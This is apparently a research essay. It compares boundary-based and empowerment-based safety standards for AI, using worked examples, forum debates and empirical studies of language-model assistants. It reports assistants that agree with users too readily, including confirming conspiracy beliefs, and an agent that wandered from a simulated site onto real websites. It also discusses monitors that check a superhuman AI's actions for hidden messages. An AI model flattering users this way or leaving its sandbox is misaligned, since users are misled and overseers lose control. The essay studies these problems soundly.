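Abel and colleagues' theorem connects the two flows in the middle column. It can't cover the other two, because the definitions in their framework exclude those flows. An agent in the framework chooses its actions using only past observations and actions, and the environment responds only to the same history, so every agent has a perfect boundary by definition. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations affect an agent's internal state instead of its actions, but this still counts only influence that comes in through observation.

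They also proved that plasticity and empowerment limit each other. For a given agent and environment over the same stretch of time, their sum can't exceed the amount of information that the agent's observations or its actions could carry, whichever is less. Suppose the robot names one of the four places at random, and the person always goes there. The robot's words determine the person's movements, so the person's plasticity is 2 bits. The movements add no information beyond the robot's words, so the person's empowerment, calculated from what they actually do, is 0. Standard empowerment is still 2 bits, because the person could have gone to any of the four places. Infiltration is 0, because the instructions reached the person through their senses.

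Zarncke argues in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* that real boundaries have to leak, because otherwise an agent couldn't learn, communicate or cooperate. That is true if any incoming information counts as a leak. But under Critch's definition, a person can learn and talk without any infiltration, because of the role that perception plays in it.

Other researchers have connected empowerment to active inference, a theory associated with Karl Friston that also uses Markov blankets. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) discusses empowerment as one of three formal accounts of what can motivate an agent without an external reward. It is about what agents might maximise, not where their boundaries are. Wilson and colleagues, including Friston and Polani, argue that exploring increases an agent's empowerment, but they don't prove a theorem about Markov blankets.

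Their example is a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At first, left and right offer the same even odds of cheese or a shock, so they count as one option. The cue is a second option, which gives the agent log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. Once it enters either arm, it is trapped there and has 0 bits. After visiting the cue, it can tell all three options apart and has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Information that comes in through perception can therefore increase an agent's control, which is a good reason for a boundary measure not to penalise such information.

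Wilson and colleagues calculated these numbers from the agent's beliefs, which in this maze are accurate. They call this subjective empowerment, while objective empowerment uses the true effects of each action. In the hall, the lie reduces the person's subjective empowerment from 2 bits to 1 and leaves their objective empowerment at 2. But a lie can also raise subjective empowerment. If the cue in the maze pointed the wrong way and the agent trusted it, its subjective empowerment would still rise to 1.58 bits, but it would get a shock when it went looking for the cheese.

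## Where do the two standards disagree in concrete cases?

In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), Chris Lakin suggests that an AI could keep people largely safe by preserving their boundaries, which he prefers to call "membranes". He acknowledges that an intact membrane gives you only bare-minimum safety and control over what is inside it, and doesn't guarantee that anything good happens outside.

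A commenter replied with seven test cases, and davidad judged each by his own definition, under which an AI pierces a boundary if it makes an abstract model of people less accurate than it would otherwise have been. Nobody in the thread worked out how each case affects the person's options, so the last column of this table is inferred from the formulas for options.

| What someone does to you | Does it pierce your boundary, according to davidad? | What happens to your options |
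|---|---|---|
| Distracts you by speaking | Probably not | Small loss if you make more mistakes |
| Destroys all your food sources | Almost surely not | Large loss |
| Doesn't share a cure when you are dying | Definitely not | No loss compared with doing nothing, but a large missed gain |
| Encloses your house in concrete with you inside | Probably | Large loss |
| Gives you food you would have bought anyway | Probably not | Small gain |
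| Offers you a bad trade, knowing that an advertisement you just saw will make you accept | Definitely not | Gain from the offer, then a loss when you accept |
| Shows you the advertisement | Maybe | No loss, unless the measure depends on how you really behave |

### Concrete walls and empty shops

The concrete is objectionable under both standards, for much the same reason. It is the only case that davidad considers a probable violation, and his reason is that the person loses control. People can normally walk from one nearby street to another, so a model based on that assumption will make bad predictions about someone whose house has been sealed. If the person could otherwise reach 8 rooms and 1,016 places outside within an hour, their empowerment over that hour would be log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and the concrete reduces it to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

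Davidad adds that if someone is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete causes no additional prediction error. Empowerment gives the same answer, since a second layer still leaves the person with 3 bits. But measuring each agent's effect separately fails when several agents act at once. Suppose two robots each pour enough concrete to seal the house. The person would still be shut in if either robot had stayed away, so compared with what would have happened without it, neither robot has pierced the boundary or removed any options. Another commenter describes an AI that adds a small amount of toxic gas to the atmosphere, which becomes a disaster when a billion AIs do it. To catch either problem, a designer would have to judge the AIs' combined effect.

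The two standards disagree most sharply when someone destroys your food sources without touching your body. In davidad's view, this almost surely doesn't pierce your boundary. An option-based measure would show a huge loss if its time horizon is long enough. You can still reach all 1,024 places over the next hour, but over the next few months you starve and your empowerment falls to 0.

It isn't obvious why the abstract model should include people's ability to walk to the next street but not their ability to buy food there. If the model assigned shoppers a 99% chance of coming home with food, emptying every shop would be as much of a violation as locking the doors in the hall. Davidad's verdict therefore depends on what the designer includes in the model.

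Besides forbidding violations, davidad would deal with starvation by giving the AI a handful of constructive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the air breathable. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees with Lakin that designers would have to specify such goals separately, and that the list could be short enough to manage. Critch's definition already covers starvation to some extent, because it requires a hospitable environment.

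Another reply in the thread suggests extending a person's membrane to their property, but a further reply points out that most people's food belongs to someone else until they buy it. The same problem came up in the comments on *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), another of Lakin's posts, where a reader imagined an attacker who removes all the food from your local supermarkets. Lakin answered that this wouldn't violate your boundary, though it would probably violate the farmer's. On that view, an AI that bought all of a town's food at the asking price and burned it could starve the town without violating anyone's boundary. The townspeople would lose the same options whether the AI had bought the food or stolen it.

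The reader's other example was an attacker who wipes out humanity by blocking out the sun. Lakin thought this one could be a violation, but didn't say whose boundary it would cross or how.

### Withholding a cure

Davidad says withholding a cure is definitely not a violation, because failing to do something beneficial is not a counterfactual impact. Option-based objectives differ on this case. Suppose a sick person gains 1 point for each day of life, and has 10 days left without the cure or 100 with it. An AI has a task that takes 4 days and could hand over the cure while doing it. The table compares the person's value when the AI finishes, ignoring discounting.

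| How the AI counts the person's value | Without the cure | With the cure | Gain from giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, with no cap | 6 | 96 | 90 |
| Capped at the value in the starting state | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Capped at the value if the AI had done nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Only the last version matches davidad's view that the AI needn't help. With no cap, the AI has a strong incentive to give the cure, as it would if it maximised the person's empowerment. With the cap at the starting state, it still has an incentive, though a weaker one, because the person gets sicker during the 4 days and the AI loses reward for any decline, whatever the cause. Whether the AI has a reason to help therefore depends on the reference, as it did with the trapped bystander.

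Another commenter asked whether davidad's verdict would still hold if the disease was about to violate the person's boundary and the cure would prevent that violation. The verdict would hold under his definition, which counts only the prediction error that the AI adds. But in his dialogue with Lakin, davidad also accepts a plan to locate the important boundaries in the world and "somehow protect them". An AI with that aim would have a good reason to give the cure.

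Lakin's own proposals go further in this direction. He says a violation requires three conditions: there is a threat, it collides with the victim, and the victim fails to fend it off. A stabbed cat, for example, would have been fine if there had been no sword, if the sword had missed, or if the cat's skin had been thicker. An AI can prevent a violation by removing any one of these conditions, and Lakin is most interested in the last. He suggests AI could help people defend themselves with faster vaccines, stronger encryption and assistants that filter out manipulative messages.

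On this reading, respecting boundaries looks much more like increasing options. A vaccine, for example, keeps a virus out and also lets you go to places where you might have caught it. Both aims also carry the risk that people will use new powers against each other. A reader objected that people have used nearly every weapon meant for defence to strike inside someone else's boundary. Lakin shared the worry but thought encryption was an exception, since keeping a secret doesn't help you break into anyone else's computer.

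### Speech, gifts, trades and advertisements

Davidad sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. He asks whether an influence follows the usual path through the senses, as ordinary speech does. A sound would pierce the boundary only if it caused damage that isn't well described as a change in someone's mental state, or if it went beyond the conditions the model was built for. He thinks certain kinds of extreme stimuli might do so.

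Some measures of options would count even a minor distraction as a loss. Suppose the person in the hall can pursue any of four goals, with a 90% chance of success at each. With a reliability parameter ζ of 2, their goal-based power is log₂(4 · 0.9²), or about 1.70 bits. If the robot's chatter lowers the chance to 80%, their power drops to 1.36 bits. Their standard empowerment stays at 2 bits, because that measure assumes they make no mistakes.

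One reply to the seven cases puts most of the responsibility on the listener. If someone distracts you, it is usually best to become less distractible, because other people's boundaries are hard to know and anyone could exploit a right to declare their own. The exceptions are things society has agreed to forbid, such as blowing an airhorn in someone's ear. An AI that protected goal-based power would instead be quietest around people who lose concentration most easily.

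Both standards count the gift of food as harmless, but davidad's does so only if the person has the usual amount of control over whether to accept it. The formulas for options have no such condition. Suppose a robot feeds someone the same meal through a tube while they sleep. They wake up as well fed, and with as much money saved, as if they had accepted the gift, so a value function that depends only on food and money would be equally high. Davidad's definition would presumably count the tube as a violation, because food doesn't normally enter people that way.

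The option-based measures give opposite results for the bad trade. Suppose someone can afford any one of four things, and the trade would leave them able to afford only two of them. Until they answer, the offer adds a fifth thing they could do, so their empowerment over one move rises from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.32. But if the advertisement has made them certain to accept, they can attain only two of the four goals, and their goal-based power falls from 2 bits to 1. Davidad says the offer definitely isn't a violation, because it exploits a tendency that the person making the offer didn't corrupt. His answer depends on who caused the tendency, which makes no difference to how far goal-based power falls.

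He is much less sure about showing the advertisement. The model already allows for the ways people ordinarily influence each other, so an advertisement that works in those ways is not a violation, even if it is manipulative. An advertisement with unprecedented power over people would be a violation. But he considers existing advertising "already pretty bad", and calls this a weak point of the boundaries concept.

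Measures of options have a similar gap. The advertisement doesn't stop the person from doing anything, so their standard empowerment stays the same. Klassen and colleagues' version of considerate reinforcement learning can penalise the advertisement, but only if the person ends up worse off.

Davidad therefore wants separate criteria for psychological harm, including persuasion by an AI far more skilled than any human. One of his suggestions is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Less capable AIs, isolated from the outside world, would check each action the system proposed and reject it if they could read it as a meaningful message. Another commenter thought such a ban was probably unrealistic, because countries were already using such systems as weapons in economic warfare and advertisers had a direct incentive to violate boundaries. The ban would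 also stop the AI from asking for consent, so a superhuman AI surgeon couldn't ask a patient whether they wanted a tumour removed.

His other suggestion is to use a criterion for deception proposed by a writer called Mariven. The criterion requires the AI to represent people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad says is certainly not entirely accurate. He asks for more work on the problem and a wider range of proposals.

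### Hurting Steve without touching him

In the seven cases, the victim would notice the harm. Another commenter describes a harm that the victim, Steve, never finds out about. Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer without telling him. Steve's experiences and actions don't change, so no prediction about him gets worse. Bob chose the minds using his own memories of Steve, so he didn't need any information from inside Steve's membrane either.

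Empowerment doesn't detect this either, since Steve can still do everything he could before. A measure that includes what he cares about could detect it. If Steve has four goals and one of them is that these minds are well, Bob reduces Steve's goal-based power from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A value function that gave weight to the minds would also fall. But someone would have to tell the AI about Steve's concerns, and Lakin likes boundaries partly because they let an AI respect someone without knowing their preferences.

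A designer could block Bob's plan by giving the new minds membranes of their own. The commenter accepts that such patches are possible but doubts they would protect Steve from a clever AI that wanted to hurt him. People can patch only the holes they can find, and the AI could find others. The commenter compares this to keeping an AI in a box by closing every gap humans can think of.

The commenter is especially worried about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. A small group of people who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture might come to dominate the result. If the AI then wanted to hurt Steve, his membrane wouldn't protect him. The commenter would rather give each person a meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, so that it never wants to hurt them.

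The commenter objects to relying on membranes against a hostile and very capable AI, but says they might still be useful against other dangers. The objection also applies to protecting options, because an AI that wanted to hurt Steve could look for ways to do it that leave his measured options intact. For instance, it could secretly give him a drug that causes constant pain but doesn't affect what he can do. The boundary standard handles this case better, because the drug gets into his body without passing through his senses.

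### Too narrow or too wide

Another critic argues that every definition of a membrane will have at least one of two problems. If the membrane is narrow, it will be easy to describe ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it. If it is wide enough to prevent this, other people will have to pierce it all the time.

The critic's example of a wide membrane is a person who claims the entire US state they live in. Nobody could get near enough to stab them without piercing it, but their neighbours would also pierce it by going to work. If everyone had a membrane like this, the membranes would overlap constantly, and deciding which crossings were acceptable would depend entirely on some idea of implied consent. The critic concludes that no reasonably precise definition can both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety.

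Davidad and Lakin in effect accept a narrow membrane. Davidad adds constructive goals to fill the gaps, and Lakin says that preventing piercing captures only "a good chunk" of safety. This is a reasonable answer to the critic if the gaps are few. A short list could cover food, water and air, but it is harder to see what list would cover isolating someone from everyone they know, which another commenter gives as an example of harm without piercing.

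Other replies defend wider membranes. One points out that neither the critic nor anyone else has shown it to be impossible for a membrane to let in all harmless information and keep out all harmful information. But nobody has described such a membrane either. It would have to tell useful warnings from manipulative ones, which is the problem that davidad left open.

Another reply suggests combining many possible membranes and giving each a weight. Friends who work well together form a kind of shared being, as do families, companies and cities, so each could have a membrane that deserves some protection. Individual humans should get most of the weight, but preferably through a general formula rather than a rule that lists them, because a list might leave out dogs, or people who live outside the protected group. Weights would help when membranes overlap, because an AI could accept a small intrusion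 on a company to prevent a serious one on a person. But the AI would then be trading violations off against each other, and boundaries would no longer work as simple prohibitions.

One participant also conjectures that someone could prove a version of the dilemma. Suppose you pick a rule about the state of the membrane at random, favouring simpler rules, and the rule doesn't mention what is inside. The conjecture is that this rule will very probably be either too weak to stop an attacker from damaging the inside or so strict that it frustrates what the being inside wants. Even if this is true, a carefully chosen rule might avoid both problems. But the conjecture suggests that designers will have to consider what the being inside wants, which Critch and Lakin had hoped to avoid.

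### The same problem with options

Designers who measure options face a version of this dilemma. If they count only a few kinds of outcome, an AI can ruin someone without lowering the score. A measure of which rooms a person can reach wouldn't change if a robot took all the food out of the kitchen, at least until the person became too weak to walk. If they count every outcome, trivial ones, such as how useless switches are set or which square of floor the person stands on, can outweigh the ones that matter.

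Wide sets of options also overlap, as wide membranes do. Suppose two people are in a shop with one loaf left. Each can take it or leave it, so each has 1 bit of empowerment as long as the other holds back. Once one takes it, the other has 0 bits, so an AI that had to preserve everyone's options exactly could never buy the last loaf for anyone.

This is less damaging for options than for membranes, because a loss of options comes in degrees. An AI penalized for such losses could still buy the loaf if its user needed it, while the much larger penalty for destroying the town's food supply would keep it from doing that. Davidad's prediction error is also a number, so a designer could turn it into a penalty in the same way. But he wants boundaries to express injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy, and an AI shouldn't break an injunction whenever the benefits are large enough.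 With a penalty, enough small conveniences for other people could outweigh one person's food supply, unless the formula limits such trades, as Heitzig and Potham's does.

A designer could instead protect only certain options, such as access to food in general but not to a particular loaf. The AI could then buy the last loaf, but the designer would have to decide which options people are entitled to keep. Davidad makes a similar decision when he assumes in his model that people can walk to the next street.

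## Can these measures be applied to people who use language models?

The person in the hall can end up in one of four places. Nobody can list the possible states for someone using a language model, because they can type almost anything and the outcome that matters may be what they believe or decide a week later. Counting what appears on the screen has the same problem as the useless switches, on a much larger scale. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰ possible ten-word messages. If the state is just the text of the conversation, one message gives the user log₂ 10,000¹⁰, or about 133 bits of empowerment, even if the assistant ignores it.

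Some researchers therefore estimate empowerment from samples of text. Others have a language model judge conversations against a written description of what it means for a person to be in control.

### Estimating empowerment from text

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated the effective empowerment of AI agents that read and write text. They adapted Myers and colleagues' method by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two descriptions of the same position count as nearly the same state.

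Direct counting treats every new wording as a new state. When the researchers reworded the descriptions in a text version of a gridworld, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for their method. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the errors were 0.44 and 0.13.

In tests on simulated websites, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward on three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship on the shopping sites, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

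Some of the errors arose because agents had control that didn't help with the task. In 40% of its attempts on a simulated copy of Reddit, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen model went to real websites instead, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it was failing. In a customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, the smaller models made up invalid commands and got varied error messages back, so their estimated empowerment was higher than a larger model's.

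This method stays fairly close to the formula, but it measures the AI's control, not the user's. To apply it to a user, you would treat their messages as the actions and their later circumstances as the outcome, but a transcript contains very little about those circumstances. If you used the assistant's replies as the outcome instead, an assistant could raise the user's score by giving a different error message for every question.

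The method may be more useful for noticing when an AI gains control it shouldn't have. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password to log in as a shop's administrator. The average estimate was 0.27 bits when it typed valid details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (Mutual information can't be negative, so the second number reflects estimation error.) But Song and colleagues point out that empowerment doesn't measure an agent's indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is how a chatbot mostly affects people.

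### Leaving the choices to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies effective empowerment to users. Its assistant suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion and keeps typing. The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

The method relies on an upper bound:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

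A token is a word or part of a word. If the next token is nearly certain, typing it says little about how the program will turn out, so the programmer gives up little control by letting the assistant type it. The researchers use a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of an existing program is. They then train the assistant to write the longest stretch for which:

−log₂ P(stretch | program so far) < η

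Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. If η is 0.32, the whole stretch needs a combined probability above about 0.80. The first three tokens have a combined probability of 0.81, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.24, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

The researchers first tested this on 554 competition problems, with Google's Gemma 3 model playing the programmer. Gemma solved more than twice as many problems with one of the assistants they trained as with the strongest alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to write a fixed 10 or 20 tokens, so short suggestions alone don't explain the gain. However, Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistant was tested with the same model it had learned to predict. The assistant still did better than the alternatives when a Llama model played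 the programmer.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant without knowing which version they had. The comparison version was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. The researchers set η to 4 because people in a pilot had liked that setting, so a stretch needed a probability of only 1/16. In the example above, the assistant would have learned to write the fourth token too, despite its probability of 0.3.

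| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They may just have liked its shorter, less frequent interruptions, rather than having the choices left to them. The results also concern what people preferred and kept, not whether they solved more problems.

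Because the measure is an upper bound, a low value means that the next token carries little control and the assistant can safely write it, but a token with a high value may not matter either. The name of a variable, for example, can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The assistant will therefore sometimes stop when it doesn't need to, which is less harmful than continuing when it should stop.

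A more serious problem is that effective empowerment gives no weight to predictable choices. The researchers suggest that future agents could predict when a person would take an action and take it for them. That is fine for closing a bracket. But a patient who would almost certainly agree to an operation still expects the surgeon to ask, and asking adds almost nothing on this measure.

Letting people reject what the AI produces is only a partial safeguard. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI's output doesn't by itself give a person control over what that output does. For instance, a programmer might accept a long function without noticing that it deletes files.

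### Beliefs, values and actions in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

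Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The table shows how an assistant could disempower this person in each of the three ways, and how often the researchers found signs in conversations that such a distortion had happened.

| What the assistant distorts | Example | Where it happens | Conversations with signs of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The person comes to think the forest is degraded scrubland | Inside the person | 0.048% |
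| Value judgments | They value the forest, but the assistant pressures them into putting the economy first | Inside the person | None found |
| Actions | The assistant drafts a public comment that doesn't reflect their position | In what they do | 0.018% |

This definition is almost the reverse of empowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act from their own values. Locking the doors of the hall would therefore reduce the person's options without situationally disempowering them, while lying about the doors would leave every option open but give the person a false belief.

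The definition isn't a measure of infiltration either, although two of its three parts concern what Critch calls the inside. The user takes in the assistant's words through their eyes, so infiltration is 0 however much distortion the words cause. The user also keeps their empowerment, since they could still write their own comment about the forest. Klassen and colleagues' method can register a false belief, and so can goal-based power, as it did with the lie about the doors. But goal-based power covers every goal a person might have, so it wouldn't change if an assistant talked them out of one goal and into another. This gap is consistent with Davidad's view that persuasion by AI needs its own criteria.

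A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about their own health. That control creates a potential for harm whether or not the doctor misuses it.

### How the researchers classified the conversations

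The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read them. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential distortion. It also wrote short descriptions of what happened. A program grouped these descriptions by similarity, and a language model summarised each group. The summaries contain illustrative phrases but no extended quotations.

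More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that called everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture rather than precise rates.

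Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. The table's figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because the researchers could detect it only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

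Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The rate was about 5% for society and culture and for health, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Beliefs were most often at risk because the assistant agreed with the user too readily, for instance by confirming that ordinary technical glitches proved a conspiracy against the user. Fabrication by the assistant was rarely the cause. For actions, the most common pattern was that the assistant wrote a complete script for the user. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative, sent them, and later said that they regretted it and that the message "wasn't me".

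### When people like losing control

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which someone had actually adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgments or actions got lower ratings, probably because the signs often included regret. People can recognise that a message they sent wasn't like them, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory usually doesn't know that it's false.

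In the same data, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this was due to new models, more vulnerable users or changes in who left ratings.

They also tested a preference model, a program that learns to predict which responses people prefer and is used to train assistants. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over. Picking the answer it scored highest neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it much. Training an assistant with such a model therefore wouldn't reliably correct the problem.

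These ratings also complicate a more formal way to monitor users' control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose estimating a minimum for goal revelation, and so for empowerment, from two rates in a system's logs. One is p, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is q, how often they would attain it by chance. The minimum is:

p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If people get what they came for 90% of the time and would get it 25% of the time by chance, the minimum is about 1.37 bits. Calculating this doesn't require a list of every state, but it does require a way to decide when a person has got what they wanted. A thumbs-up would be a poor guide, given what Sharma and colleagues found. Reaching a goal that the assistant talked someone into would also count as a success.

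### Scoring six kinds of support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants instead of studying real users. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and tests for six assistant behaviours that should support it. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity and took one message from each group.

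Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers. Each answer starts with 10 points and loses points for each listed fault. For example, when a student asks for help working something out, an assistant loses 7 points for giving the full solution and 4 for not asking guiding questions. The table gives average scores for 25 models.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average | Some differences |
|---|---|---|---|
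| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% | Four of the newest models 62–81%, twelve older ones under 10% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 52.0%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% | xAI highest, at 50.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, OpenAI 26.1%, xAI 17.8% |
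| Encourage Learning | Helping without giving the answer away | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's girlfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

The newest of these models are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The grading is also somewhat subjective. On a sample of 900 answers, o3's grades agreed moderately with the average of several human graders (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), while individual people's grades agreed much less with the average of the others (0.32).

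Under the benchmark, an assistant should correct a user's factual mistakes but go along with their values, even if they would give up money for the sake of a palindrome. Neither empowerment nor infiltration can capture this distinction, because correcting a fact and trying to change someone's values both involve sending the user text, and neither changes the user's options. But the benchmark has no formula that could replace these measures. It grades single replies to imaginary people and doesn't measure what anyone could do afterwards.

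Supporting people's choices and keeping social boundaries don't always go together. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly involve following the user's wishes, but worst on the two that most require pushing back (deferring important decisions and maintaining social boundaries). Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at accepting unusual values. A single score would hide such differences. The score for social boundaries fell from 89.2% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but this drop alone would lower an equally weighted average of the six scores by only about 13 points.

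However, a social boundary in this benchmark differs from a boundary as Critch defines it. If a user asks an assistant to be their girlfriend and it agrees, Critch wouldn't count this as a violation if the user's own decision rule led them to invite it. An assistant that declines because the relationship could make the user dependent takes away an option the user wants. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would want the assistant to agree, and discourage developers from treating the scores as a target. An assistant trained to raise its score for social boundaries would learn to refuse these relationships even with people who understood the risks and still wanted one.

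## What must be added before guarding options counts as respecting boundaries?

An AI that protects people's options might still help them against their will, offset one person's loss with another's gain, operate on someone by force, change what people want, or overlook someone entirely. A designer can add safeguards against each of these, but every safeguard has drawbacks.

### Leaving people alone

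An AI that earns reward for increasing people's options has a reason to help them whether or not they want it to. Suppose your neighbour has filled four of the eight rooms in their flat with furniture and can't get into those rooms. A robot that earns reward for the neighbour's empowerment can gain log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit by entering the flat uninvited and removing the furniture. A cap on gains, as in the capped version of considerate reinforcement learning, removes this incentive.

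The cap has to be at the right level, because people often give up options on purpose. Zhao nearly started a research project on human empowerment but dropped it partly for this reason. Zhao's examples are tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Suppose a protester could walk to any of four places until a friend tied them to the trunk. Their empowerment has gone from 2 bits to 0, and a robot could restore it by cutting the rope, even though the protester chose to be tied up.

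| How the robot counts the protester's empowerment | Leaves the rope | Cuts the rope | Gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Capped at the level before the protest | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Capped at the level if the robot does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last version leaves the protester alone. Sleep raises the same difficulty. A commenter who sketched an AI that would maximise everyone's agency said one problem with it was that people might not be able to go to sleep.

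A longer time horizon solves some of these cases and makes others worse. The lunar-lander copilot that Du and colleagues trained hovered when they gave empowerment too much weight, and Zhao concludes that human empowerment isn't safe to maximise. The blogger whose proposal Zhao was criticising replied that hovering maximises only short-term empowerment. If the lander had limited fuel and its pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing would keep more options open. But Zhao points out that an AI with a very long horizon would never let a person spend their money. The blogger accepted that such an AI favours saving over spending, and suggested matching its discount rate to the person's own or relying on learned human values for the short term. Either remedy requires the AI to learn something about what the person wants.

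The strictest cap restrains an AI but leaves it no incentive to rescue anyone. The cap also doesn't forbid anything. If a robot takes a shortcut through your neighbour's flat and leaves everything as it was, the neighbour's options are unchanged and the robot loses nothing.

Another commenter suggested that an AI should offer help, as Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, did, instead of imposing it. The designer could then reward gains only when the person has accepted the offer. This would allow rescues, but it would also give the AI a reason to pester people until they said yes.

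### A floor under every goal

Even with a cap, a loss of options is only a penalty, so an AI will accept it if the task is valuable enough. Alexander Turner, one of the inventors of attainable utility preservation, described a stricter standard called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set:

what the person can attain with the AI on ≥ what they can attain with the AI off

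Each side is the payoff the person could expect if they had that goal and pursued it with their actual abilities. In Turner's example, a person without the AI can choose donuts or dogs. The AI can also provide pancakes, but once it is on, it alone decides what happens. If it always provides pancakes, it obstructs anyone who prefers donuts or dogs. If it always provides donuts, it obstructs anyone who prefers dogs, and vice versa, so it can't avoid obstructing someone. When the person can still act after the AI is on, the AI can avoid obstructing them without knowing what they want, by leaving them enough control to get it themselves.

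Turner considered only one person, but a designer could apply the test to each person separately. Suppose the person in the hall and a colleague might each want to reach the kitchen or the street. The table shows each person's chances of success under two plans the robot could follow.

| | Robot off | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, kitchen | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Person, street | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
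| Colleague, kitchen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colleague, street | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

A robot that maximises the total chooses Plan A, and one that maximises joint empowerment might too. Non-obstruction rules out Plan A because a colleague who wants the street would be better off with the robot switched off.

Heitzig and Potham's formula for combined power, which penalises inequality much more than a sum does, ranks Plan B first. Without Plan B, it would rank Plan A slightly above leaving the robot off, at −1.98 bits against −2 (with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and only these goals). The formula also sums over each person's goals, so a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. If the robot bricks up the kitchen door and opens doors to two new rooms, the person can attain five goals instead of four, and their power rises from 2 bits to 2.32, even if the kitchen was the room they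 wanted.

Somebody has to choose which goals count. Turner leaves out goals that any AI would obstruct, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, and he would be happy for an AI to obstruct torture. He also allows a small decrease in someone's ability to reach a goal, since otherwise trivial effects would count as obstruction. But if 1,000 robots may each lower someone's chance of reaching a goal by 0.001, together they could take it from 1 to 0.

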